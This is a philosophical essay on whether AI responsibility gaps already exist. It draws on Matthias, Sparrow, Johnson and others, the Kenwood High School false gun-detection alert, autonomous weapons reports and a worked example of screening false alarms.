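# Whether AI responsibility gaps already exist or belong to the future

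## What a responsibility gap is and what it would mean for one to exist now

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and someone ought to answer for it, but no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Other writers have since applied it to autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the software public agencies use to make decisions. They still disagree about whether any such gap has occurred.

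On the future view, no responsibility gaps exist yet, because they arise only with full autonomy, when a machine acts in an open setting and nobody can foresee or correct the particular action in time. On the present view, learning systems already in use produce gaps. A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data or experience, not from rules a programmer wrote line by line. On the no-gap view, someone is always responsible for what an AI system does, and that will stay true of later systems.

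An incident at an American high school provides a concrete case for the dispute. On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The district's security cameras feed video to Gun Detect, a program from the company Omnilert that searches for objects resembling firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the times. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued an alert, after its own monitoring staff had reviewed the images. By 7:06 school safety officials and a police representative had also reviewed the images, found no threat and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who had viewed the original alert, contacted the school's resource officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Four students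 allege that police came with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. The district and the police defend the first steps but concede problems with the handling of the cancelled alert. Maryland's inspector general for education found two faults: users who enlarge the image on a phone can miss the cancellation message, and school procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as if they were live. No court has yet ruled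 on the students' claims.

According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent. The inspector general traced the alert to a combination of the student's hand movements, the object's position and the way it reflected light. Nobody programs this kind of software with a rule that such a combination counts as a gun.

### Control, knowledge and three kinds of responsibility

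People usually excuse someone from blame if she could not have prevented the outcome, or if she could not have known that it might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) includes both points among the conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The control condition is the requirement that a person had enough control over an outcome to deserve blame for it. The knowledge condition is the requirement that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. (The encyclopedia adds that the person must have been free to choose, but writers on responsibility gaps argue mostly about control and knowledge.)

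Not knowing something doesn't excuse a person who should have known it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and causes a crash. She is responsible even if she had never heard of the rule, because knowing it is part of being a driver. What a person should have known also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a self-copying "worm" on the internet as an experiment, when such programs were still new, and lost control of it because it spread much faster than he expected. It is debatable whether he was negligent, but a programmer who did the same today could not use the newness of such programs as an excuse. A gap that rests on ignorance can therefore close as people get used to a kind of system, even if the system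 itself stays the same.

Philosophers also disagree about what a person must control to be responsible. The commander of an autonomous drone may not control which vehicles it bombs but still decide whether to take the risk of sending it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that control over that risk is enough to partly ground responsibility. Matthias held that responsibility requires control over what the machine does, and that nobody has enough of it.

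"Responsible" also has more than one meaning, and the Kenwood students probably have several in mind. Blameworthiness means being a fair target of blame for a wrong. Answerability means that others can rightly demand an explanation or justification from someone, whether or not blame follows. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame.

Kiener (2024) separates the three in *AI and Responsibility* with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, so he is not blameworthy. Kiener thinks he is still answerable, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has an obligation to guard against. The parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he would wrong them by shrugging it off as bad luck. He can answer briefly that he did his best and it was not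 enough. Under strict liability in law, by contrast, proof of due care does not help the defendant.

Kiener's account, applied to AI, leads to a version of the no-gap view. When a driverless lorry hits a pedestrian, engineers, testers, compliance staff and users may all owe an answer, so the problem would be that too many people are answerable. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not accept the notion of answerability this depends on. David Shoemaker, whose work on answerability much of this literature uses, holds that the lorry driver is not answerable for the accident. Someone who accepts the notion may still think that the victim deserves more than an explanation.

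### How a learning system gets its behaviour

Developers train a learning system on examples. For a gun detector, these would be images with and without firearms, each correctly labeled. The system uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image into a score. A training procedure repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The developers then use the system on images it has never processed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly describe medical diagnosis software that trains on well-established cases before doctors apply it to unknown ones. They add that neither the doctor nor, to an important extent, the designers can inspect how the software separates a positive diagnosis from a negative one.

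In many products the parameters stay fixed after training, so developers can test the same system that customers will use and publish its error rate. They cannot predict which inputs will cause errors, but they can know that some will. A system that keeps learning in use is harder to vouch for, because its parameters change with new data and the version that causes harm in March may differ from the version that passed its tests in January. Sony's robot dog AIBO, from 1999, was an early household example. It learned its owner's phrases and adapted its walk to the shape of the house. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to vehicles whose performance could in principle change from one second to the next in response to new data. Many products fall in between, with parameters that stay fixed until the maker installs a retrained version.

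If only machines that change while in use can behave in ways people can't foresee, the fixed systems now common in offices and hospitals give weak support to the view that responsibility gaps already exist. But if unexplained errors on new cases are enough to make a machine's behavior unforeseeable, fixed systems meet that condition too.

### Four definitions

For fifteen years the debate ran without an exact definition. Himmelreich wrote in 2019 that he knew of none in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions, and supplied one for what he called an important kind of gap. Such a gap exists exactly when three conditions hold together:

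1. a merely minimal agent does something;
2. no one is responsible for it;
3. had a human person done it, that person would be responsible.

Himmelreich's "merely minimal agent" can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. He uses "decide" in a weak sense that includes a driverless car stopping at a traffic light. His example of such an agent is a future drone that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Because a responsibility gap requires an agent, floods and landslides don't create one. The requirement still allows some odd cases, since animals are also minimal agents, as Himmelreich notes, and companies may be too.

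Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defined responsibility gaps differently in 2018. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the field (Da Silva 2024), sets out their two conditions. First, it must seem fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to some degree. Second, either there is no one it is fitting to hold to account, or each candidate is fittingly accountable only to a lesser degree. The gap is thus a mismatch between the accountability that seems called for and the accountability available. The definition does not mention machines, and it allows for a gap even when someone is partly accountable.

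*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) gives the narrowest of the four definitions. A responsibility gap exists when no one is responsible for something an autonomous system does, in the sense that the system's autonomy makes it unjust or unfair to blame anyone. Königs calls a system autonomous if it can operate without human intervention in complex environments and make decisions that do not rest on concrete human instructions. Some authors would add that people must want to hold somebody to account, which Königs treats as optional. He assumes that responsibility disappears entirely rather than shrinking, and he sets aside the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people each contribute a little to an outcome.

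Königs also fairly objects to Himmelreich's comparison with a human. For any harm, one can imagine a person who did the same thing and was culpable, and another who did the same thing but had an excuse, so the comparison gives no answer until someone fills in the details. But if the system's autonomy must be the whole reason no one is responsible, as Königs's own definition requires, a case in which autonomy, secrecy and a muddled chain of contractors jointly excuse everyone is hard to classify.

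Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused on only one of four responsibility gaps. This is the culpability gap, which arises when, for example, an automated driving system is involved in an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision. An active responsibility gap arises when engineers, managers or users are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm from the systems they build or run. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace these gaps partly to organisations, and they hold that software which does not learn can also produce them.

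Da Silva objects to grouping all this under one name. An agency could publish good explanations of its software and still leave nobody to blame for a wrongful decision, so a remedy for one "gap" may do nothing for another. The objection seems right, and it counts against any quick argument from the four gaps to the view that responsibility gaps already exist. A patient who gets no explanation has a real grievance, but someone may still be to blame for the diagnosis.

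| Definition | What the machine must be like | Does a mere shortfall count? | What follows for timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelreich | An agent in a thin sense | No | Possible now, if some system in use counts as an agent |
| Köhler, Roughley and Sauer | No requirement | Yes | Possible now, and possible before computers |
| Königs | Autonomous enough to excuse everyone involved | No | Possible now only if current systems are that autonomous and nobody was careless |
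| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | No single requirement; it need not learn | Yes | Possible now for all four gaps |

Whether a ferry disaster counts as a responsibility gap depends on the definition. On March 6, 1987, the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge and nearly two hundred people died. The inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts penalised nobody to a degree that seemed appropriate. Da Silva, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, lists the sinking among the prominent examples of a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses it as an example of a case that is not a gap, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. A crewman had left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them and the designers had made mistakes. On a mismatch definition, then, gaps have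 existed for decades and are not specific to AI, while on Königs's definition the ferry is irrelevant.

A writer can settle whether responsibility gaps already exist just by choosing a definition. Gaps belong to the future by definition if only a fully autonomous machine could open one and no such machine exists, and they are already here by definition if every unexplained decision counts as one. The question is worth asking only if a gap is a case where someone should answer for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it, and if the definition leaves open what sort of machine could cause one.

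Much of the precision in this field's definitions has come from sceptics. Königs lists Himmelreich and the trio of Köhler, Roughley and Sauer among those who deny that AI produces gaps, and he himself calls the gap "somewhat of a philosophical mirage" until its believers specify when it occurs. He finds Matthias's original characterisation rather unclear.

### Nobody responsible, nobody found, nobody pursued

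Reports of AI harm often end with the remark that no one has taken responsibility. This can be true in three situations, only one of which is a responsibility gap.

Perhaps no one is responsible, because every person involved acted with due care, none could have foreseen or prevented the harm, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can bear blame. Even a thorough investigation would then find no culprit.

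In other cases, someone is responsible but cannot be identified. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of stepping in chewing gum, where the person who dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone. On the chapter's reading, the ferry case also belongs here, as do many software failures. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine massively overdosed six patients because of software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the investigators' conclusion that it is hard to blame a single person, and adds that many of those involved could have acted differently.

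In the remaining situation, everyone knows or could easily find out who was responsible, but no one holds them to account. The victim may be unable to afford a lawyer, the agency may close its file, or the company may settle and say nothing. Da Silva doesn't count this as a responsibility gap, because the responsibility exists and just isn't enforced.

The three situations may feel identical to the person in handcuffs, and they may call for equally urgent reform. But only the situation in which nobody is responsible could show that responsibility gaps already exist.

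It may also be that nobody ought to answer for a harm, though this is easy to forget when the harm is serious. When a storm destroys a house after the authorities have taken every reasonable precaution, the owner may want a culprit, but no one in this debate thinks there should be one. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, rely on this possibility in denying that gaps exist. They argue that some harms from autonomous machines are blameless, and that designers, manufacturers, regulators and others are indirectly to blame for the rest. This view is looser than the view that someone is always responsible, because it allows that some harms are nobody's fault. A believer in gaps therefore has to show, for the same harm, that someone ought to answer for it and that nobody is responsible, even indirectly.

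### Questions to put to a case

With these distinctions in hand, anyone who offers an incident as evidence for or against present gaps should be able to say:

1. Is this a harm for which someone ought to answer, or a misfortune like storm damage?
2. What did the software contribute, did its behaviour come from learning, and did it keep learning in use?
3. Who could have prevented this particular harm, and who could have lowered the risk of it?
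4. What did each of those people know, and what should they have known?
5. If nobody has answered for the harm, is that because no one is responsible, because no one can trace the responsible person, or because no one has pursued that person?
6. What is missing: someone to blame, someone to explain, or someone to pay?
7. Would the difficulty remain if a clerk or an ordinary rule-based program had done the same job?

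The answers for Kenwood High School come easily at first. Armed police should not detain teenagers over a snack, so someone ought to answer for what happened. People had control, since officials cancelled the alert within two minutes and the call to the resource officer came eleven minutes after the cancellation. They also had reason to know the risk. Matthews reports that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. Some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so this is not an error rate. A clerk could have caused the same scene by sending a mistaken warning and then a cancellation that was easy to miss. On the facts so far, this looks like a case with several people to question and an unsettled division of fault among them.

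But if an officer had been standing at the school gate at 7:04, Omnilert had tested its software thoroughly, and the image would have looked like a gun to any careful reviewer, the same students might still have ended up in handcuffs, with no missed message or sloppy procedure to blame. A defender of the present view would say that nobody in this version controlled or could have foreseen the alert that caused the harm. The obvious reply is that the district chose to connect more than 7,000 cameras to a detector that was bound to err somewhere, and that whoever makes such a choice answers for the consequences.

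## What the first papers claimed about present and future machines

Writers who disagree about whether responsibility gaps already exist also disagree about what the first papers on them claimed. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, took those papers to be about future machines, but Matthias wrote in 2004 of machines "in development or already in use". A close reading can settle what the first writers believed about the machines of their day, but their papers offer little evidence about whether those beliefs were correct.

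### How learning breaks the link between maker and user

Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* with the control condition, which he says includes knowing the facts and being free to act otherwise. He discusses moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, so the gap he describes would affect court rulings as well as private moral judgments.

He argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual defines who is responsible for what. The manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior and control it. By switching it on, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something outside the list, it has a construction fault and the manufacturer is responsible. The manual can be unwritten. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame,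 because nobody expects candles to explode.

Learning upsets this arrangement. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An operator is responsible only for behaviour she can control, and the manual gives her that control by telling her what to expect.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so no manual written at the factory can list its behaviour.
3. The operator therefore lacks enough control to be responsible for what it does.
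4. The manufacturer lacks it too, because the behaviour now depends partly on what the machine encountered after the sale.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and nobody else had more control than they did.

Matthias goes through the main programming techniques to show that manufacturers lose control. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix any error, and every error is hers. An expert system draws conclusions from stored rules. She may not know how it will combine them, but she can still read and correct them. A neural network has no readable rules, so she can only test it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Because it keeps doing this after installation, earlier tests no longer show how it will behave, and its designer has to permit errors so that it can learn. In genetic programming, simulated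 evolution writes the program. Mobile robots and software agents also operate where their maker can't observe them, so she may not hear of a fault until long afterwards.

The argument depends on what kind of control responsibility requires. A lift manufacturer can't foresee which passenger will wait too long, but it can measure how often long waits occur. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He says no more about it, although people often blame one another for taking a known risk, and Himmelreich's drone commander is responsible for exactly that reason. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual fails to warn of the dangers, but he calls this a different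 point, though for someone who holds the no-gap view it is almost the whole issue.

Matthias starts with an example in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. He doesn't call this a gap. He then imagines that the vehicle learns from experience and falls into a hole because of what it learned, and he does treat this case as an example of the problem. If a gap requires that someone ought to answer for the harm, he needs to explain why someone ought to answer for the learning vehicle but not for the other one, and he never quite does so.

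### Which of Matthias's machines existed

Matthias describes his four examples as systems "in development or already in regular use", but some were much more real than others.

| Example | Status in 2004 | The harm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lifts | In regular use in office towers | An executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses a meeting |
| Lung cancer diagnosis from biopsy images | A research system, meant for places without a senior pathologist | A patient without cancer receives a cancer diagnosis |
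| A Mars vehicle that learns to judge terrain | Hypothetical; the Pathfinder vehicle avoided obstacles but did not learn in this way | The vehicle falls into a hole |
| An AIBO robot dog that changes its gait to save its battery | Hypothetical; Sony sold a simpler version | The robot runs into a small child and injures him |

He cites product descriptions from the manufacturers Otis and Schindler for the lifts, and he explains why such a system has to keep learning. If a conference fills one floor of a tower for a week, idle lifts should wait there until it ends. He admits that some of the learning experiments with AIBO, as well as his own example, required modified robots that were not on the market. He thinks this doesn't matter, because the manufacturer could easily make the changes. He also lists other machines as being in use, including electronic noses that judge the ripeness of bananas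 and collision avoidance for unmanned submarines, but he cites research papers for these, not product descriptions.

The cancer example fits Matthias's argument least well. The system's designers tuned it to avoid missing cancers and accepted more false alarms as a result. Matthias excuses the programmer because this limitation was known in advance, and adds that society as a whole chose to use a risky technology. So people foresaw this kind of error and decided to accept it. Matthias also defines the gap in terms of machines whose rules change during operation, but he doesn't say that this system keeps learning once it reaches a clinic.

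He reports no actual accident with any of the four machines. The only one he shows to have been in service makes a businessman late, and the most serious harm, to the child, requires a robot that nobody could buy. His paper is therefore evidence that in 2004 a careful observer thought the conditions for a gap were already in place, but it contains no actual case of a gap.

### Sparrow's three candidates

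In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. He thinks fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. Killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin", in his view. His test case is an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners.

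He considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each of them:

- **The programmer.** She would be responsible if she had been negligent. But she may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that she could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares her to a parent whose children have left home.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and answers for it if they do. Sparrow grants that the comparison may be close enough if the weapon is merely unpredictable. If such weapons are "really choosing their own targets", he thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the deaths.
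- **The machine.** Responsibility makes sense only for something that people could punish, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as troubling as sending a human soldier.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons. If they do, they will wrong either the victims, because nobody answers for the harm done to them, or the officer who is blamed for something he could not control. An army could therefore avoid the appearance of a responsibility gap by punishing an officer unfairly.

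Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. But a commander who arms children does something gravely wrong, partly because he hands life-and-death decisions to people who cannot answer for them. One could say the same of an officer who sends out a machine he can't control.

Sparrow fairly clearly places the problem in the future. He begins with several pages on weapons that armies already had or had on order, including an American munition designed to search 33 square miles for targets and choose how its warhead would explode. But he says that many existing autonomous weapons are "fire and forget" systems, which raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. In his view, requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for the short to medium term, until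 combat became too fast for a person to stay involved. Nine years later, Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) opens with military and policy circles still expecting the extensive deployment of autonomous weapons in the future.

One passage in *Killer Robots* does not fit this timetable. Sparrow mentions research on cockpit software that interprets radar data and shows the pilot icons marking each object as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies crucially on the icons. Sparrow says a version of his problem arises here too, and asks, without pursuing the question, whether the pilot would still be responsible if the information were wrong. This version of the problem doesn't require a weapon that acts alone, and someone who reads a computer's risk score before refusing a loan is in a similar position to the pilot.

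Public reports from the summer of 2026 conflict on whether anyone has used a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself. In July, Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* described fully autonomous weapons as already in use, citing reports that Ukraine killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. On August 25, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that machines might soon target people autonomously, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026) stated that there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported more narrowly that experts knew of no confirmed use directly against people, and quoted a Red Cross official, Laurent Gisel, as saying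 that armies already use autonomous weapon systems on the battlefield. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a test in which Ukrainian drones reportedly had full authority to select, strike and kill targets. That claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government, which officially fields no such weapons, has not confirmed it.

A confirmed killing of this kind would not by itself prove Sparrow right. A drone that recognises and attacks vehicles or uniforms may do so without anyone being able to foresee or stop the particular strike, and that would count as full autonomy. But Sparrow's argument against blaming the officer requires a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and aims. If the drone is only unpredictable, his comparison with artillery applies and the officer who launched it remains responsible.

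### Johnson's reading and Matthias's words

In a paper published online in 2014 and in print in 2015, Johnson defends the business ethicist Richard De George's claim that people, not technology, are responsible for what people do with technology. She takes the idea of a responsibility gap as a challenge to this claim. According to Johnson, those who foresee a gap "do not claim that current agents have the kind of autonomy" that would leave no human responsible, only that future agents will or may have it.

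This is right about Sparrow, apart from the remark about pilots, but it is hard to reconcile with Matthias. Johnson herself quotes his statement that "presently there are machines in development or already in use" that act without human intervention and change their own rules, and she reports that he describes such systems before making his argument. In the same passage he refers to "an increasing class of machine actions" over which nobody has enough control. Elsewhere he calls the gap "ever-widening", which implies that it had already opened, and he ends by writing that the spread of such machines "will not permit us to ignore this gap any longer".

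Johnson's reading still has some support. Two of Matthias's four examples are openly hypothetical, the harms are invented, and "in development or already in use" doesn't specify how many of the machines were in use. Matthias also never describes the machines of 2004 as fully autonomous. But his argument requires only a machine that changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so that neither its maker nor its user can predict it. An office lift could meet that condition, while the autonomy Johnson has in mind seems much more demanding.

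Matthias claimed, on thin evidence, that responsibility gaps already exist, while Sparrow mostly placed them in the future. It is therefore a mistake to cite the two together in support of either view. Johnson earlier described this literature as being about a future problem, but in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) she cites both men for a gap that arises because the creators of algorithms could not understand how their algorithms reached results.

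### Accepting the machine and accepting that nobody answers

Johnson's main argument doesn't depend on her reading of Matthias. She holds that a gap, if one ever occurs, will result from human choices and not from the complexity of the technology. Historians and sociologists of technology have found that technology does not develop along a fixed path. Engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public influence it in different ways. As an example, she cites a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense that suggested a shift from robots that act alone towards robots that support human decisions.

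In her view, a gap would come about only if people accepted machines that nobody understands or controls and also accepted that no human is responsible for what those machines do. She points out that people can accept the machines without accepting the lack of responsibility. Accountability, as she uses the word, is a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences if the explanation is poor. People create such relationships through laws, professional codes and ordinary expectations, and they can create them for unpredictable machines too. She sees a good reason to do so, because it keeps pressure on developers to make the machines safe.

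She goes too far when she accuses the earlier writers of believing that technology follows its own logic to an inevitable end. Matthias says that society can't do without learning machines because most citizens would not accept giving up what the machines do, which is a claim about what people want. Sparrow expects an arms race, but he wrote his paper to persuade people not to deploy the weapons.

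A more serious problem is that Johnson's argument may not address the gap Matthias had in mind. A legislature can require lift manufacturers to pay for the damage their lifts cause, and an industry can require its engineers to explain every failure. These decisions create liability and answerability, but they do not give the manufacturer control that it lacked on the day of the accident. If control is a condition of fair blame, as Matthias assumes, a society could follow Johnson's advice fully and still have harms for which nobody is blameworthy.

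Johnson has two possible replies. She mentions several writers who reject the control condition because people already hold one another responsible for things they could not control, as under strict liability. Strict liability gives this reply limited support, because it concerns who pays rather than who deserves blame. The better reply starts from her point that people choose to release these machines. Even if they cannot control the machine, they control that decision, and others can blame them for it if it was reckless. This reply does not cover cases in which releasing the machine was reasonable, everyone took care and someone still got hurt. Neither Matthias nor Johnson says much about whether such a case is more than an accident.

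By 2026 people had largely accepted machines that nobody fully understands. Johnson's 2022 paper describes algorithms as routine in decisions about loans, criminal sentences and medical treatment, and notes that programmers of machine-learning systems do not know exactly how those systems produce their results. It is less clear that nobody controls the systems, since people still choose the training data, run the tests and decide where to use them.

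There is much less evidence that people have accepted that nobody is responsible. Johnson quotes a policy statement in which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, says that institutions should be responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even when they can't explain those decisions in detail. The UN secretary-general has likewise told governments that any rules on autonomous weapons must make people accountable, according to Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025).

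In her 2014 paper, Johnson pays little attention to a third possibility, that people put the machines to work and never settle who answers for them. This can happen without anyone approving of it. She came close to describing it in 2022, when she judged that accountability for algorithms was "not yet constituted" because there were many calls for it but hardly any agreed standards for how to design an algorithm or when to use one. Investigators of a bridge collapse can compare each beam and calculation with a recognised standard, but they often have nothing comparable for a bad algorithmic decision.

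Helen Nissenbaum had warned of something similar in 1996, when most software still followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument. She feared that as computers took over more tasks, there would be more harms that no one stepped forward to answer for. She named four causes: many people contribute to each system, programmers dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. None of these requires a machine that learns, so her worry already applied to the machines of 1996, eight years before Matthias. But she was describing obstacles that hide or protect people who are at fault, which is different from a responsibility gap.

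Cooper and colleagues think that machine learning has made one of the four excuses, blaming a bug, more believable. They write that in 1996 it may have been plain that calling an error a bug was a way to dodge blame. Today a developer can say, with some justice, that a certain rate of error is part of how the technology works. If a program for detecting skin cancer is right 94 percent of the time in tests, the developer can describe any particular misdiagnosis as one of the expected errors. A developer can also use this explanation to hide negligence, for instance when the program's accuracy drops in use because nobody checked whether it suited the patients at a new hospital. They also describe how hard it is to trace a harm through software that one company trained and another adapted, but they regard this as a technical challenge that people can address.

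## Whether today's learning systems leave people without enough control to be blamed

Matthias invented his accidents, but his argument doesn't depend on them. It rests on four features of learning machines that, in his view, take control away from the people who make and use them:

1. Nobody can inspect the code.
2. The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour.
3. The machine learns during use.
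4. Supervision by an expert is impossible or too expensive. The machine may have better information than the expert, as a radar-based flight control system does, or it may be too fast and handle too many variables, like the computer that controls a nuclear power plant.

He says that the loss of control is gradual and that its extent varies with the technique. The same is true of four kinds of system in use in 2026.

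| System | Code nobody can inspect | Shaped by surroundings | Learns during use | Supervision impossible or too costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical image classifier with fixed parameters | Yes | Only through its training images | No | For every scan, perhaps; for every alarm, no |
| Recommender retrained on live data | Yes | Yes | Yes, in steps | For each recommendation, yes; for overall results, no |
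| Driverless car | For the learned parts | Mostly through data the company collects | Not usually between updates | Yes, in the seconds before a crash |
| AI agent with memory | For the model, yes; for its stored notes, no | Yes | Yes, through its notes | For every step, often; for risky steps, no |

The classifier fits the list worst. Nobody can read off its rule for what counts as a tumour, but its parameters don't change after installation, so the maker's tests still apply to the product the hospital is using. But the error rate may rise if the hospital changes, for instance by buying a new scanner or serving older patients.

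Supervising a classifier is also easier than Matthias allows. In a footnote on his lung cancer example, he dismisses having a human expert verify the diagnoses, because the machine was meant for places that have no such expert. A rural clinic today could send only the positive results to a pathologist in a city. She would never see the scans the machine had cleared, but she could catch false alarms before anyone began treatment.

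A recommender chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. The company records what people click on and retrains the system on those records, sometimes daily or more often. Each version therefore depends on what earlier users did, including any who were trying to manipulate it. Of today's systems, this is the most similar to Matthias's adaptive lift, and it has all four features. When a recommender is retrained in steps, each version stays the same long enough for engineers to try it on a small share of users, compare it with the previous one and go back if the results are worse. Matthias's claim that nobody could fully check such a system, even indirectly, because it is always changing, is therefore too strong here, although engineers can't review each of the millions of recommendations.

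A driverless car combines learned software with rules that engineers wrote by hand. The learned software might recognise a cyclist, for example, though the mix of the two varies between companies. Most of the learning happens at the company between updates, and engineers can test the result before it reaches the road.

Supervision is the harder problem for cars. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines Jacinta, whose self-driving car takes a detour down a tree-lined street. A child runs out, but striped shadows delay detection by the sensors, and the car alerts Jacinta to take over when she has too few seconds to do so. Porter distinguishes the literal ability to intervene from the practical ability, and Jacinta has only the literal one. For those few seconds, nobody can foresee or correct what the car does, which is how full autonomy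 was defined at the start. If a few seconds are enough, full autonomy doesn't belong to the future. Someone who thinks it does would have to require that it last longer or cover more kinds of action.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. The model's parameters typically stay fixed while it works, but the agent also saves notes about earlier tasks. The software feeds these back to the model later, so the agent's behaviour changes with experience. Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices notes that one supplier's bills never need checking, and three months later it pays a forged one. An employee could have read and deleted the note because, unlike the parameters, it is in plain language, much like the rules of an old expert system. But someone who reads the notes still can't know exactly how the model will use them. The company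 could also require approval for each step, though an employee who approves every step may save little time by using the agent.

The features that Matthias described are therefore common in 2026, but they don't always occur in the same system. Learning during use, the feature he relied on most, is missing from some of the systems that make serious decisions. In all four cases, the choices people make beforehand affect how often errors happen but don't let them stop a particular error. Whether that is enough control for blame depends on whether blame requires being able to stop the particular error.

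### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a screening programme tests 50,000 healthy people with a classifier that has a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one as possibly having cancer. The expected number of false alarms is 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(50,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 31, so the total will very probably fall between 940 and 1,060. The chance of no false alarms is then 0.98^50,000, which is less than 10^−400.

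For any one healthy person, though, the best forecast is a correct result, and that forecast is right 49 times out of 50. The managers know what kind of harm is coming and roughly how much, but not who will suffer it.

The managers also have some control over the number of false alarms. Most classifiers produce a score, and someone decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Raising that threshold enough to halve the false alarm rate would spare about 500 people, but the programme would probably miss more cancers. The managers could instead pay a radiologist to check every alarm, which would mean rereading about 1,000 scans of healthy people and the scans correctly flagged as cancer, rather than all 50,000.

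The managers foresaw this kind of harm, but that alone is usually not enough to blame them. A health ministry that vaccinates a million people may know that a few will have a serious reaction, but people don't normally blame it for each one if the vaccine was worth giving. Because the managers can't claim ignorance, though, they must show that the benefits justified the false alarms, that they took reasonable steps to reduce them, and that they looked after the people affected.

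Now suppose the false alarm rate was 2 percent in the developer's tests but is 5 percent at this hospital, because its scanners are older and nobody checked. There will be about 2,500 false alarms, and a check would have prevented 1,500 of them. Somebody is to blame for those 1,500, but no patient can show that hers is one of them, only that there is a 60 percent chance it is. This is a problem of proof and not a responsibility gap, because someone is responsible even if nobody can tell which patients the fault harmed.

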